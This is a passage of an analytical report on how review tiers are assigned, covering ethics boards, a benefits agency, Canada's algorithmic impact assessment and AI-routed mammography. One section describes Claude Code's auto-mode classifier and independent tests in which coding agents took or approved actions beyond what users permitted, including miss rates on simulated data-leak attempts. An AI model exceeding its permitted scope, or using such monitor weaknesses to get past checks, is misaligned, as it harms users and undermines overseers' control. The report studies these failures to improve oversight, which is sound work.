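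The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval around the 17% figure (10 of 60) runs from about 9% to 28%. The charts are also an imperfect standard, because two careful readers might answer their questions differently. The charts assigned roughly 140 or more of the protocols to a full board, and the boards had exempted only four of these, which were the worst errors. So the boards recognised most of the serious studies, but their exemptions were much less reliable than the label implied.

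### Why errors in the lightest tier matter most

If a study that needs full board review is assigned to expedited review by mistake, a reviewer still reads it and can escalate it. A study wrongly classed as exempt usually gets no later review that could catch the mistake. Under UC San Diego's *Level of Review*, exempt studies have no expiry date and need no continuing review, and researchers can change them without telling the board as long as the changes would not affect the exemption. The researchers make that judgement themselves, so a study can also change enough to need a higher tier of review without anyone else knowing.

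The lightest tier also tends to be large. At VCU, a university in Virginia, about 40% of active protocols were exempt in July 2018, or 850 to 950 studies. If a sixth of them had needed more review, as in the VA sample, around 150 studies would have been in the wrong tier. VCU's actual error rate may be quite different, but even a modest rate matters when a tier is this large and few people look at its studies again.

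Errors of this kind may surface only by accident. Patel and colleagues describe a large project to reduce bloodstream infections in Michigan hospitals, which Johns Hopkins University's board treated as exempt. After the results were published, OHRP said that the hospitals should have obtained full board approval and patients' consent. People disagreed about whether the project was research or an effort to improve care, but the dispute began too late to affect its review.

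The benefits agency's own estimates also support this. If the software mislabels a termination as a reduction, one caseworker still averts, on average, $160 of the $224 in harm that a panel would have averted. If it mislabels the termination as a renewal, probably nobody reads the file, and none of that harm is averted. An agency with limited time to check its tier assignments should therefore start with the cases labelled as renewals, even though most of them are harmless.

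### Measuring agreement with kappa

Percentage agreement is easy to calculate but can be misleading when one tier is much more common than the others. Two assigners who put nearly everything in the light tier will agree most of the time even if they choose the remaining cases at random. Kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each assigner uses each tier:

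kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

Suppose two caseworkers independently sort the same 100 cases into a heavy and a light tier.

| | Second caseworker: heavy | Second caseworker: light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First caseworker: heavy | 15 | 10 | 25 |
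| First caseworker: light | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 cases, an observed agreement of 80%. Each rates 25% of cases heavy. If they assigned those ratings at random, they would both choose heavy 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25) and both choose light 56.25% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), so chance agreement is 62.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or 0.47, which means the caseworkers achieved a little less than half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The 80% figure overstates how well they agree on heavy cases, since the table shows that the second caseworker confirms only 15 of the 25 cases the first rates heavy.

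Kappa depends strongly on how common the heavy tier is. If the caseworkers had agreed on 2 heavy cases and 78 light ones and disagreed on the other 20, with each rating half of those heavy, they would still have agreed 80% of the time, but kappa would fall to 0.05. The agency should expect low values when few cases are serious, and be wary of comparing its kappa with that of an organisation with a different mix of cases.

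The direction of disagreement also helps explain its cause. If the first caseworker had given the heavier rating in all 20 disputed cases, kappa would rise only slightly, to 0.49, but that caseworker would clearly have a lower threshold than the other. An even split suggests a vague criterion or careless reading instead. With three or more tiers, the agency can use a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between panel review and no review more heavily than one between neighbouring tiers.

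Estimates of kappa from small samples are imprecise. For the 100 cases above, the 95% confidence interval around 0.47 runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.68, so the agency could not tell whether a rise to 0.55 after a training day was real. Assigners can also agree on the wrong tier, so no value of kappa shows that their assignments are correct. Sending a single protocol to many boards cannot yield a useful kappa, because chance agreement depends on how often each board uses each tier across many studies.

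### What the evidence from AI adds

*AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* was the earliest large attempt to sort AI systems under the EU's categories, and is now mainly of historical interest. appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, published it in March 2023, when the law was still a draft. appliedAI classified 18% of systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases mostly concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

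*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, covers 628 German start-ups under the law as adopted. The researchers could not classify 69 of them (11%). They judged 25.4% of the other 559 to be high-risk, based on each company's riskiest product. The two studies used different samples and methods, so the difference between 40% and 11% does not show that the final text reduced uncertainty. Both came before the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026.

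Some of the 69 failures arose partly because the assigner lacked facts about the system. One company's battery-analysis software could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure. Another company's software tracks people's movements on video, and its public description does not make clear whether it can identify them. Software that plans shifts may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers but high-risk if it relies on characteristics of the employees. A better-written law would not settle such cases by itself, but an organisation that sorts proposed uses of AI can avoid much of this problem by asking for the missing facts on its intake form.

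The researchers also compared software with people. Five language models each classified every product, and the majority label went to two human reviewers, who could overrule it. The software's label matched the final one for 501 of the 559 start-ups, or 89.6%, with a kappa of about 0.84. Nearly all the errors overstated the risk. The software labelled 49 low-risk companies as high-risk and did not miss any of the 142 that the reviewers considered high-risk.

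That record is less reassuring than it looks because the reviewers saw the software's label before choosing their own. If the models labelled a high-risk product low-risk and both reviewers accepted the label, the mistake would count as agreement. A fair test would have people classify the products without seeing the software's answer. The voting rule also broke ties in favour of the lower tier, which is questionable if the aim is to avoid under-classification. The models are now well behind the best available, so the accuracy figure is a poor guide to what current software could do.

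*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a small experiment on single actions by AI agents. Turan assembled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying software to a test environment, and deliberately included many ambiguous or disguised ones. Three raters judged how risky each action was. Their overall agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The pairwise values were 0.42, 0.47 and 0.71.

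The raters were language-model personas that Turan had set up to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so they must have disagreed on at least 42 actions, a third of the set. Some disagreement was built in, because the personas were given different attitudes to risk. The 0.52 is therefore a poor estimate of how well human reviewers would agree, especially on an ordinary mix of actions. Turan acknowledges that the personas are only a proxy.

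The experiment does show how much attitudes to risk can affect tier assignment even when every rater has the same information. More facts on the intake form would not have made the pragmatic and cautious personas agree. An operator has to decide how much risk it will accept and write that into the criteria, or each reviewer will apply a different standard. For example, the criteria could specify that an agent may install packages from an approved list but must ask about all others.

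### Choosing a remedy

The remedy should depend on the pattern of errors. The agency can get a first indication of that pattern from its ordinary records if it assigns cases to caseworkers at random. Each of the five caseworkers handles about 180 reductions a month. If one sends 20 of them to the panel and another sends five, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the two are probably applying different thresholds. This comparison takes almost no work, but it cannot show which caseworker is right, or whether two who escalate equally often are choosing the same cases.

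**Shared test cases** can show whether caseworkers assign tiers consistently. The agency would give every caseworker the same files, have them assign tiers without conferring, and compare the results with each other and with an answer agreed in advance. Forty cases at three minutes each would take the five caseworkers ten hours in total, or $450 of staff time. The agency should pick the files by hand, because a random sample of 40 would contain only about four that were not routine renewals. It should include cases near a boundary, such as the $60 reduction that leaves a claimant short of the rent. The resulting kappa will describe performance on hard cases rather than on the normal workload.

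The UK's Shared Ethical Debate exercises for research ethics committees offer a model for testing consistency. As McWhirter and Eckstein explain in a presentation on inconsistent ethics committees in Australia, the organisers send a real application to about twenty committees. Each committee reviews it at its next meeting and returns the minutes, which the organisers analyse and report back on. The exercises compare the committees' opinions and reasoning, but not the tiers applications are assigned to. To test tier assignment, the organisers would have to send out applications that had not yet been assigned and ask the people who normally assign them to choose a tier for each.

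The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has suggested something similar. According to HHS, it recommended in 2023 that the department bring people together to examine ways of measuring boards' effectiveness, and listed mock protocols and peer audits among the options. HHS also says there are no validated measures of how well boards protect participants. Tier assignment is easier to test than protection as a whole, because the written criteria supply at least a provisional answer.

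**Precedent files** help when the criteria are too vague to settle a recurring question. *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* describes a "decision bank" that Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre, a Toronto hospital, built to store its ethics board's past decisions by theme. *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent* (Seykora, Coleman and colleagues, 2021) pilots ways of summarising decisions so that boards can reuse them. Relias Media's *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions* reports that Holly Fernandez Lynch, who worked on the pilot, hopes boards will eventually be able to search such summaries routinely and share them between institutions.

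Precedent need not make a system rigid, because a board can depart from a past decision as long as it explains why, according to Harvard Medical School's article. A more serious risk is that a precedent file spreads mistakes. If the VA's boards had used their 60 exemptions as precedents, one in six would have led later assigners to exempt a study that needed review. Assigners would have agreed with each other more often while following the criteria less. Before adding a case to the file, the agency should check its tier against the written criteria and record which facts decided it, so that a caseworker can see whether a new case resembles the old one. If the same question keeps coming up, it is better to rewrite the criterion.

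A second assigner reduces individual oversights. If each assigner wrongly chooses the light tier for one in five of the cases that belong in the heavy tier, and their errors are independent, both will make that mistake in only one in 25 of those cases. But a second assigner is too expensive to use everywhere. In the 100-case example, sending every disputed case to the heavy tier would also raise that tier's load from 25 cases to 35. The second assigner should not see the first one's choice, or the comparison will have the same weakness as the start-up study.

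It makes sense to limit this to cases near a boundary. Suppose the agency's software marks 400 renewals a month in which the payment changed slightly, and a caseworker spends three minutes deciding whether each one is really a reduction. That takes 20 hours a month. If the caseworker moves 40 of them up to single review, those reviews take another 13 hours and 20 minutes. The agency has no spare hours, so it would have to give up 200 of its 900 monthly audit checks.

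By the agency's estimates, reviewing 40 genuine reductions averts about $800 of harm, while the 200 audit checks would avert at most $100 by correcting errors in the files checked. But the exchange also lowers the chance of spotting a faulty rule among the renewals that the software did not mark. The software will not mark cases it gets wrong with high confidence, so the agency should keep most of its audit checks for renewals that appear far from any boundary.

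## Choosing who assigns the tier

Test cases and precedent files improve the work of whoever assigns the tiers, but the agency still has to choose who that is. Applicants can classify their own cases, an officer with no stake in the outcome can do it for them, or software can do it.

| | Applicant | Independent officer | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the case in detail but may misread the criteria | Knows the criteria but only as much of the case as the file contains | Has only the data it receives |
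| Incentive | Saves time if the tier is lighter | Gains little either way, but may over-classify to avoid blame | Has none of its own, but its operator may tune it to stop fewer cases |
| Cost to the reviewing body | Almost nothing | Staff time for every case | Almost nothing per case after set-up and testing |
| Speed | Minutes | Minutes, plus the wait for an officer | Seconds |

Staff time limits who can assign tiers at the benefits agency. An officer who spent three minutes assigning a tier to each of its 10,000 monthly decisions would use 500 of the caseworkers' 600 hours, so software has to assign most of the tiers. But if the agency's departments proposed five new uses of AI a month and an officer spent an hour on each, the work would take only five hours.

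### The US exemption questionnaire

In 2015, American regulators proposed letting a web-based questionnaire determine whether a study was exempt. They did not require one in the final rule, partly because no such tool was in wide use. By then the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal funds, was testing one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* describes the pilot, which ended in 2017.

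The questionnaire closely followed OHRP's decision charts. Investigators at 10 universities used it on 542 cases, taking less than 15 minutes on average, and each university's board classified the same cases independently. The questionnaire fully processed only 264 cases. It flagged roughly 30% of all cases because they involved children, prisoners or a researcher's own students, or needed a closer look for other reasons. It flagged another 120 because the answers suggested that investigators were struggling with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects".

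The questionnaire's result matched the board's decision in 81% of the remaining 264 cases. The Association suggests that agreement might have reached 94% without two kinds of disagreement. In at least 10 cases, the university's rules were stricter than the federal rules, and in up to 23, the investigator had misunderstood the exempt categories. The counts of matching cases below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

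| Basis for the figure | Matches | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases in the pilot | 214 | 542 | 39% |
| Fully processed cases | 214 | 264 | 81% |
| Counting the 10 stricter-rule cases as matches | 224 | 264 | 85% |
| Also counting the 23 misunderstandings as matches | 247 | 264 | 94% |

A questionnaire should refer a study of prisoners to a person, so the exclusions are not failures in themselves. But because of them, the 81% applies only to the easier half of the cases, and the questionnaire would have saved the boards little work on the other half.

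The adjustment for stricter local rules seems fair if the aim is to test whether the questionnaire applies federal rules correctly. The adjustment for misunderstandings is much harder to accept, because applicants misreading the categories is one of the main risks of self-classification. The 94% better describes what the questionnaire might achieve if clearer wording removed every such mistake.

The boards' answers were also an imperfect standard. In the VA sample, a quarter of the boards' exemptions did not match OHRP's charts. Since the questionnaire followed the same charts, it may have been right in some of the roughly 50 cases where it disagreed with a board. The agreement rate also does not distinguish studies wrongly exempted from those wrongly sent to the board.

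The pilot also showed that the questions did not adequately screen for studies that collected sensitive information, such as reports of crime or drug use, along with data that could identify people. The designers added questions to send those studies to the board, explained the definitions more fully, and limited the tool to surveys, interviews, classroom research and existing data. They also moved the disqualifying questions to the start. In a live demonstration, an investigator learned in under four minutes that their project was ineligible.

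Universities differ in how far they rely on the applicant's answers. Iowa State University's *Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) bars teams with a conflict of interest from using its questionnaire and warns that the result is correct only if every answer is accurate. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions* let researchers assess their own studies, but they may not start until the university's compliance office confirms the exemption. Oregon's arrangement takes staff time, but it means a second person checks the assessment before a study is assigned to the lightest tier.

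A fall in submissions is poor evidence that self-classification works. *Self-certification tool formalizes process to decide between QI and research* describes a board that let staff certify their own projects as quality improvement rather than research. Formal submissions dropped sharply, but they would have dropped whether or not the certifications were correct. The board would have to check a sample of the certified projects to find out.

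### Asking applicants for facts

British applicants also misjudged which tier their applications belonged in. According to the Health Research Authority's *Proportionate Review toolkit*, many applications for Proportionate Review did not meet the criteria, and staff had to transfer them to full review. This delayed the applications. The HRA therefore published the online questions described earlier, which take no more than five minutes to answer.

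Most of the tool's questions have factual answers, such as whether a medical device will be used for its intended purpose and on its intended population. Where a term needs interpretation, HRA gives examples. A prick test, a swab or a small blood sample counts as "minimally invasive", but a smear test does not. For most types of research, applicants then answer a broad question about whether the study raises any other material ethical issue, such as an excessive combined burden on participants or genetic tests with wider implications for them. This question covers issues the others leave out, but it again relies on the applicant's own judgement about whether the study deserves a lighter review, so staff have most reason to check this answer.

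In *Smarter proportional research ethics review*, Allen, Israel and Thomson advise institutions to ask specific questions, with probing sub-questions and links to guidance, rather than rely on questions like "Is this a low risk research project?" They also recommend having an experienced ethics officer or chairperson confirm the result, and keeping the answers so that the institution can later check whether the questions send projects to the right tier. Their advice rests on their experience as consultants who design such systems, not on a trial. But the American pilot supports it, since many investigators in the pilot had trouble with the official definitions.

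Answers to factual questions are also easier to verify. If a department at the benefits agency declares its new software "low impact", an officer can only agree or disagree. The agency could instead ask whether the software can reduce or stop a payment, how many claimants it affects each month, and whether a caseworker can reverse its output before the rent is due. An officer can check those answers against the software's specification and then assign the tier. This helps with honest mistakes, but deliberate misdescription needs other remedies.

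### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government uses a longer questionnaire for AI and other automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. Departments must complete it when they start designing a system and again before putting the system into use. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department has taken to reduce that risk.

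| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The tool adds up the risk points and converts the total to a percentage of 169. A score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% at Level II (moderate), up to 75% at Level III (high), and anything above that at Level IV (very high). Higher levels bring stricter requirements, including more human involvement in decisions.

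A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score, which can lower the system's level. A system with 49 risk points scores 29% and belongs at Level II, but the deduction reduces its score to about 42 points, or just under 25%, which is Level I.

Adding up points can let low scores in some areas hide a severe effect in another. A system with the maximum score for both decision and impact but no points elsewhere would have 60 points, or 36%, and count as moderate. No real system is likely to score exactly like that, but a designer can prevent the problem by letting certain answers, such as "the system can end a person's income", set a minimum level whatever the total.

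A more worrying instruction is to choose the lowest-scoring option when a department does not know an answer. A department that has not checked its data for bias may therefore get a lower score than one that has checked and found a problem. Ethics boards, by contrast, usually send unforeseen cases to the heavier tier. Completing the questionnaire again before launch should correct some of these answers, but only if the department has learned the facts by then.

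The department that wants the system answers the questions, so it largely assigns its own tier. It must consult its lawyers, and its privacy officials should review the assessment before publication. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat oversees compliance and helps departments interpret the questions. Under its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems at Level II or above also need peer review. A department that scores its system too low can therefore end up at Level I and avoid the review that might have exposed the mistake.

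Publishing the answers partly fills the gap, since anyone can read them and challenge those they think are wrong. For instance, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage Employment Insurance work show 30 risk points, a Level I rating and no requirement for peer review.

The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the government has revised the assessment repeatedly and that officials call it a work in progress. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. The Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* require departments to publish the assessment and the peer reviewers' findings, at least in summary, before a system launches. The Secretariat has also written a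 guide to make departments' answers more consistent, which suggests that the answers varied. Apparently no one has published a test of whether two teams would give the same system the same score, but the Secretariat could run one cheaply by having two departments assess the same few systems.

### Software that sorts an agent's actions

Claude Code's auto mode leaves tier assignment almost entirely to software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three ways an action could pass as of March 2026.

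The allowlist covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.

Edits inside the project also go ahead without a check, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control.

**The classifier**, a language model, reviews everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project. Its first stage is a fast filter that gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to lean toward blocking. If the filter flags the action, the second stage reasons step by step and either blocks or allows it.

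When auto mode blocks an agent, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and hands the decision to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not argue for its own action, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of self-classification. It also removed the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier has less information about the case. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a computing job by its number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

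Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate on its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, and the miss rate on two sets of dangerous actions.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

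The reasoning stage reduces false alarms but lets through more dangerous actions. It reviews only actions that the filter has flagged, so it can release them but cannot catch anything the filter missed. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 100,000 actions the reasoning stage would prevent about 8,100 false alarms and let through about 10 more dangerous actions. This is worthwhile if a dangerous action does less harm than about 780 false alarms, which may be the case for a hobby project with backups but probably not for a company's live customer database.

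False alarms also affect how often a person has to step in. On average, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions with the fast filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

The 17% rests on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

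These figures may not describe the current product. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company has since given the classifier more information about the files at risk and added a category of actions it should never approve. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, after a test in which auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than human approvers did. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

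### Independent tests of the software

Outside researchers have found a much higher miss rate on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded that scope, compared with Anthropic's miss rate of 17%. The researchers attribute the difference to their deliberately ambiguous tasks and do not treat the two results as contradictory.

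Part of the problem was that the lightest tier was too broad, like an exempt category that admits studies needing review. About 37% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier never received. Anthropic let these through because users can undo them, but an edit to a file that controls other systems can have effects beyond the project. Narrowing the tier would not have been enough, because the miss rate was still 70% among actions that did reach the classifier.

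*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same set of tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. The three approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions, and stronger models did not consistently do better. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files but did not say that it should delete only the user's own.

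The researchers then added the missing rule to each request and submitted the same actions again.

| Agent | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas Anthropic's reasoning stage reduced one but increased the other. Clearer criteria can therefore reduce both at once, which making the software more or less cautious cannot do. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the rules stated, they attempted no out-of-scope actions.

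Real users will probably see smaller gains. Yang and colleagues took the added rules from the answer key, so the rules were always complete and correct, while a user who writes their own will forget some. The original approvals also may not all have been errors by the software, since nobody had told it the rule. But if an action could do serious damage and the request does not make clear whether it is allowed, an assigner should stop and ask.

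### A trial that counted missed cancers

All of these tests compare the assigner's decisions with somebody's opinion of the right answer. Researchers in Sweden could compare their assigner's decisions with what later happened to patients. In their randomised trial, AI decided how many radiologists would read a mammogram, an X-ray used to screen for breast cancer. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every scan.

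In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used AI risk scores from 1 to 10 to decide how many radiologists would read each scan. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

The results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared.

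| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Only 7.2% of the scans in the AI group went to two radiologists because of their score, and the group needed 44.2% fewer readings in total. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, but chance could explain that difference because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the result met their standard for being no worse.

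This test is stronger than the others because interval cancers reveal misses in the light tier. A cancer that one radiologist overlooks often causes symptoms before the next screening, and its diagnosis does not depend on whether anyone agrees with the AI's score. Some interval cancers were not visible on the earlier scan, so the count includes more than mistakes, but randomisation should have spread those cases about equally between the groups. The exemption pilot had no comparable outcome because nobody followed the studies to see whether participants were harmed.

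The trial does not show how much of the benefit came from routing. Routing explains most of the saved work, but radiologists may have found most of the extra cancers because the AI also showed them each scan's risk score and marked suspicious areas on scans with higher scores. The researchers used one AI product and one make of mammography machine in a single region of Sweden, so a screening programme elsewhere would need to check that the result holds there.

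The trial also doesn't support leaving the lightest tier unread, because a radiologist still looked at every scan. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. The other 10% to 13% had lower scores, and no radiologist would have read scans with those scores if the trial had used AI to replace both radiologists for them.

Software updates can also change who gets the heavier review. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version of the same product gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older one. This update was an improvement, but another could make routing worse even if the written rule stayed the same. An operator should therefore test each new version on old cases before installing it.

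### Dividing the work at the benefits agency

The agency can also count outcomes, such as payments it later has to restore. If it wants to replace its sorting software, it could randomly assign claimants to the old or new version and have caseworkers check 450 unreviewed renewals from each group every month, without telling them which version sorted each case. If the old version mislabelled 1% of these cases and the new one 2%, the caseworkers would find about five errors against nine in the first month, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After a year the totals would be about 54 and 108, a clear difference. The agency should also decide in advance what result would stop the test, as the Swedish researchers did. They checked the results after 80,000 women had enrolled and required more than three detected cancers per 1,000 in the AI group.

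The agency should also not let the AI that decides on payments label its own decisions. If the same system cuts a payment and labels the decision a renewal, the agency is still relying on self-classification. A separate program can compare the new payment with the old one and send every cut to a caseworker. This program needs no language model and is easy to test. Caseworkers can then spend their time on changes the comparison misses, such as a renewal that leaves the amount unchanged but moves the payment date to a week after the rent is due.

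## Detecting and deterring moves toward lighter review

Comparing the old payment with the new one catches a mislabelled cut, whatever the cause. Most tier assignments have no such simple check. They depend on what someone writes about a case, and that person often saves time or money if the case is put in a lighter tier. When the agency finds a case in too light a tier, it has to find out why, because the right response depends on the cause.

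### Misunderstanding, convenience and gaming

Some applicants choose a lighter tier because they misunderstand the criteria and believe it is correct. Others choose it because it is quicker, without thinking much about whether it fits. Applicants who game the review tiers know or strongly suspect that the case belongs in a heavier one, and deliberately describe, divide, relabel or route it to get lighter review.

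| Cause | Traces in the records | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Errors go in both directions and cluster around a few hard terms | Reword the question and add examples |
| Convenience | Errors lean toward the lighter tier and cluster where the heavier one is slow, but nobody hides them | Speed up the heavier tier or remove needless requests |
| Gaming | Errors lean toward the lighter tier, and the description omits or contradicts facts the applicant knew | Verify facts, audit and penalise |

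These traces are only clues, since an applicant may leave out a fact because the form did not ask for it. Saved drafts give better evidence. Suppose the agency's online form asks whether new software can stop a payment. A department answers yes, learns that its proposal therefore needs committee review, and changes the answer to no ten minutes later. The department may have corrected a mistake, but the software did not change in those ten minutes, so an officer should ask for an explanation.

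Mistaking confusion for gaming, or the reverse, does damage because penalties push confused applicants to over-classify, and training shows those gaming the system which answers lead to the light tier.

### Five routes to a lighter tier

| Route | How a department at the agency might use it | What an auditor could find |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable description | It calls software that recommends terminations "decision support" | The form and the software's manual disagree |
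| Splitting a case | It proposes a document reader, a risk score and a letter writer as three small tools | Several small proposals share a team, a data source and a launch date |
| Relabelling as outside scope | It calls a new scoring rule a "system update", which needs no proposal | The software's change log contains changes that match no proposal |
| Choosing a lenient reviewer | It waits to submit until a particular officer is on duty | One officer handles far more of the department's proposals than chance would explain |
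| Standing permission | It gets blanket approval for "minor changes" and uses it for years | A growing share of changes passes under an old approval |

An officer who reads every form carefully may notice a favourable description, but may not notice that a project was split into parts submitted weeks apart, and cannot notice a project that nobody submitted. To find those, the agency has to compare proposals with one another and with records that applicants do not control, such as purchase orders and change logs. Assigning proposals to officers at random stops applicants from choosing their reviewer and adds almost no work. Standing permissions need an expiry date and a count of how often people use them.

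### How strong the ethics-board evidence is

Undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) showed that applicants can game an ethics board. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that they invented a medical-device company and sent a fake study to three independent boards, which they had picked partly for their light initial paperwork. The device, meant to help women heal after surgery, resembled examples of "significant risk" devices in Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, but the investigators told one board that the FDA had already cleared it for sale.

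That board accepted the claim as proof that the device needed no further risk assessment. It asked for a consent form in simpler language, then unanimously approved the study, calling the device "probably very safe". A quick search of the FDA's online database would have found no such clearance. The full board reviewed the study, so one false claim was enough to get a risky study through the heaviest tier of review.

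The other two boards did not approve the study, although they also failed to question the researcher's fake CV or medical licence. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol, and the other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. The investigators gave up because they lacked the expertise to invent these documents. Asking for evidence that an honest applicant already has seems to be an easy and effective defence.

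The investigators also set up a fake ethics board, whose office was a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol, asking to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made inquiries. This suggests some demand for quick reviewers, but not necessarily for lenient ones, because the advertisements also described the board as "HHS approved". The board really was on the HHS register, but the three employees who handled about 300 board registrations a month, along with 300 applications from research institutions, did not check whether the information was true.

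The test shows that a determined liar could get a fake protocol approved in 2009, but it doesn't measure how often applicants lie. One of the three boards approved the protocol, and even if the boards had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the approval rate would run from about 1% to 91%. ProPublica identified the approving board as Coast IRB, which admitted to vulnerabilities and promised reforms. According to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*, Coast announced in April 2009 that it would close.

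Surveys suggest that researchers sometimes avoid the rules, mostly in small ways. In *Scientists behaving badly*, Martinson, Anderson and de Vries (2005) anonymously surveyed American scientists about their conduct over the previous three years. Of the 3,247 who replied, 0.3% admitted ignoring major aspects of the requirements for research on people, and 7.6% admitted circumventing minor ones. Many respondents probably did no research on people, so the rates among those who did could be higher. But circumventing a minor requirement might mean taking a shortcut with a consent form, which has nothing to do with the choice of review tier.

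Evidence on relabelling research as quality improvement is weaker still. People disagreed over whether the Michigan infection project described earlier was research, so it would be unfair to call its label an attempt to game the review system.

*Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs* (Young, 2019) reports the opposing view of Erica Heath, a consultant and retired IRB director. Heath thinks that researchers who file under the wrong tier, or do not file at all, have mostly misunderstood the definitions, and doubts that they are trying to get away with anything. Christine DeLussey of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia puts more weight on incentives, saying that investigators generally want the lowest level of oversight and that about 10% of studies come in as exempt but do not qualify.

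These views are compatible, but the details better support Heath's. The studies most often misfiled at DeLussey's hospital use patients' existing records, and the exemption for those studies has complicated conditions. Boards also receive studies for expedited review that could have been exempt. Gaming cannot explain that error, because it takes the researcher more time. In the American questionnaire pilot, misunderstood categories accounted for up to 23 of the roughly 50 disagreements with the boards.

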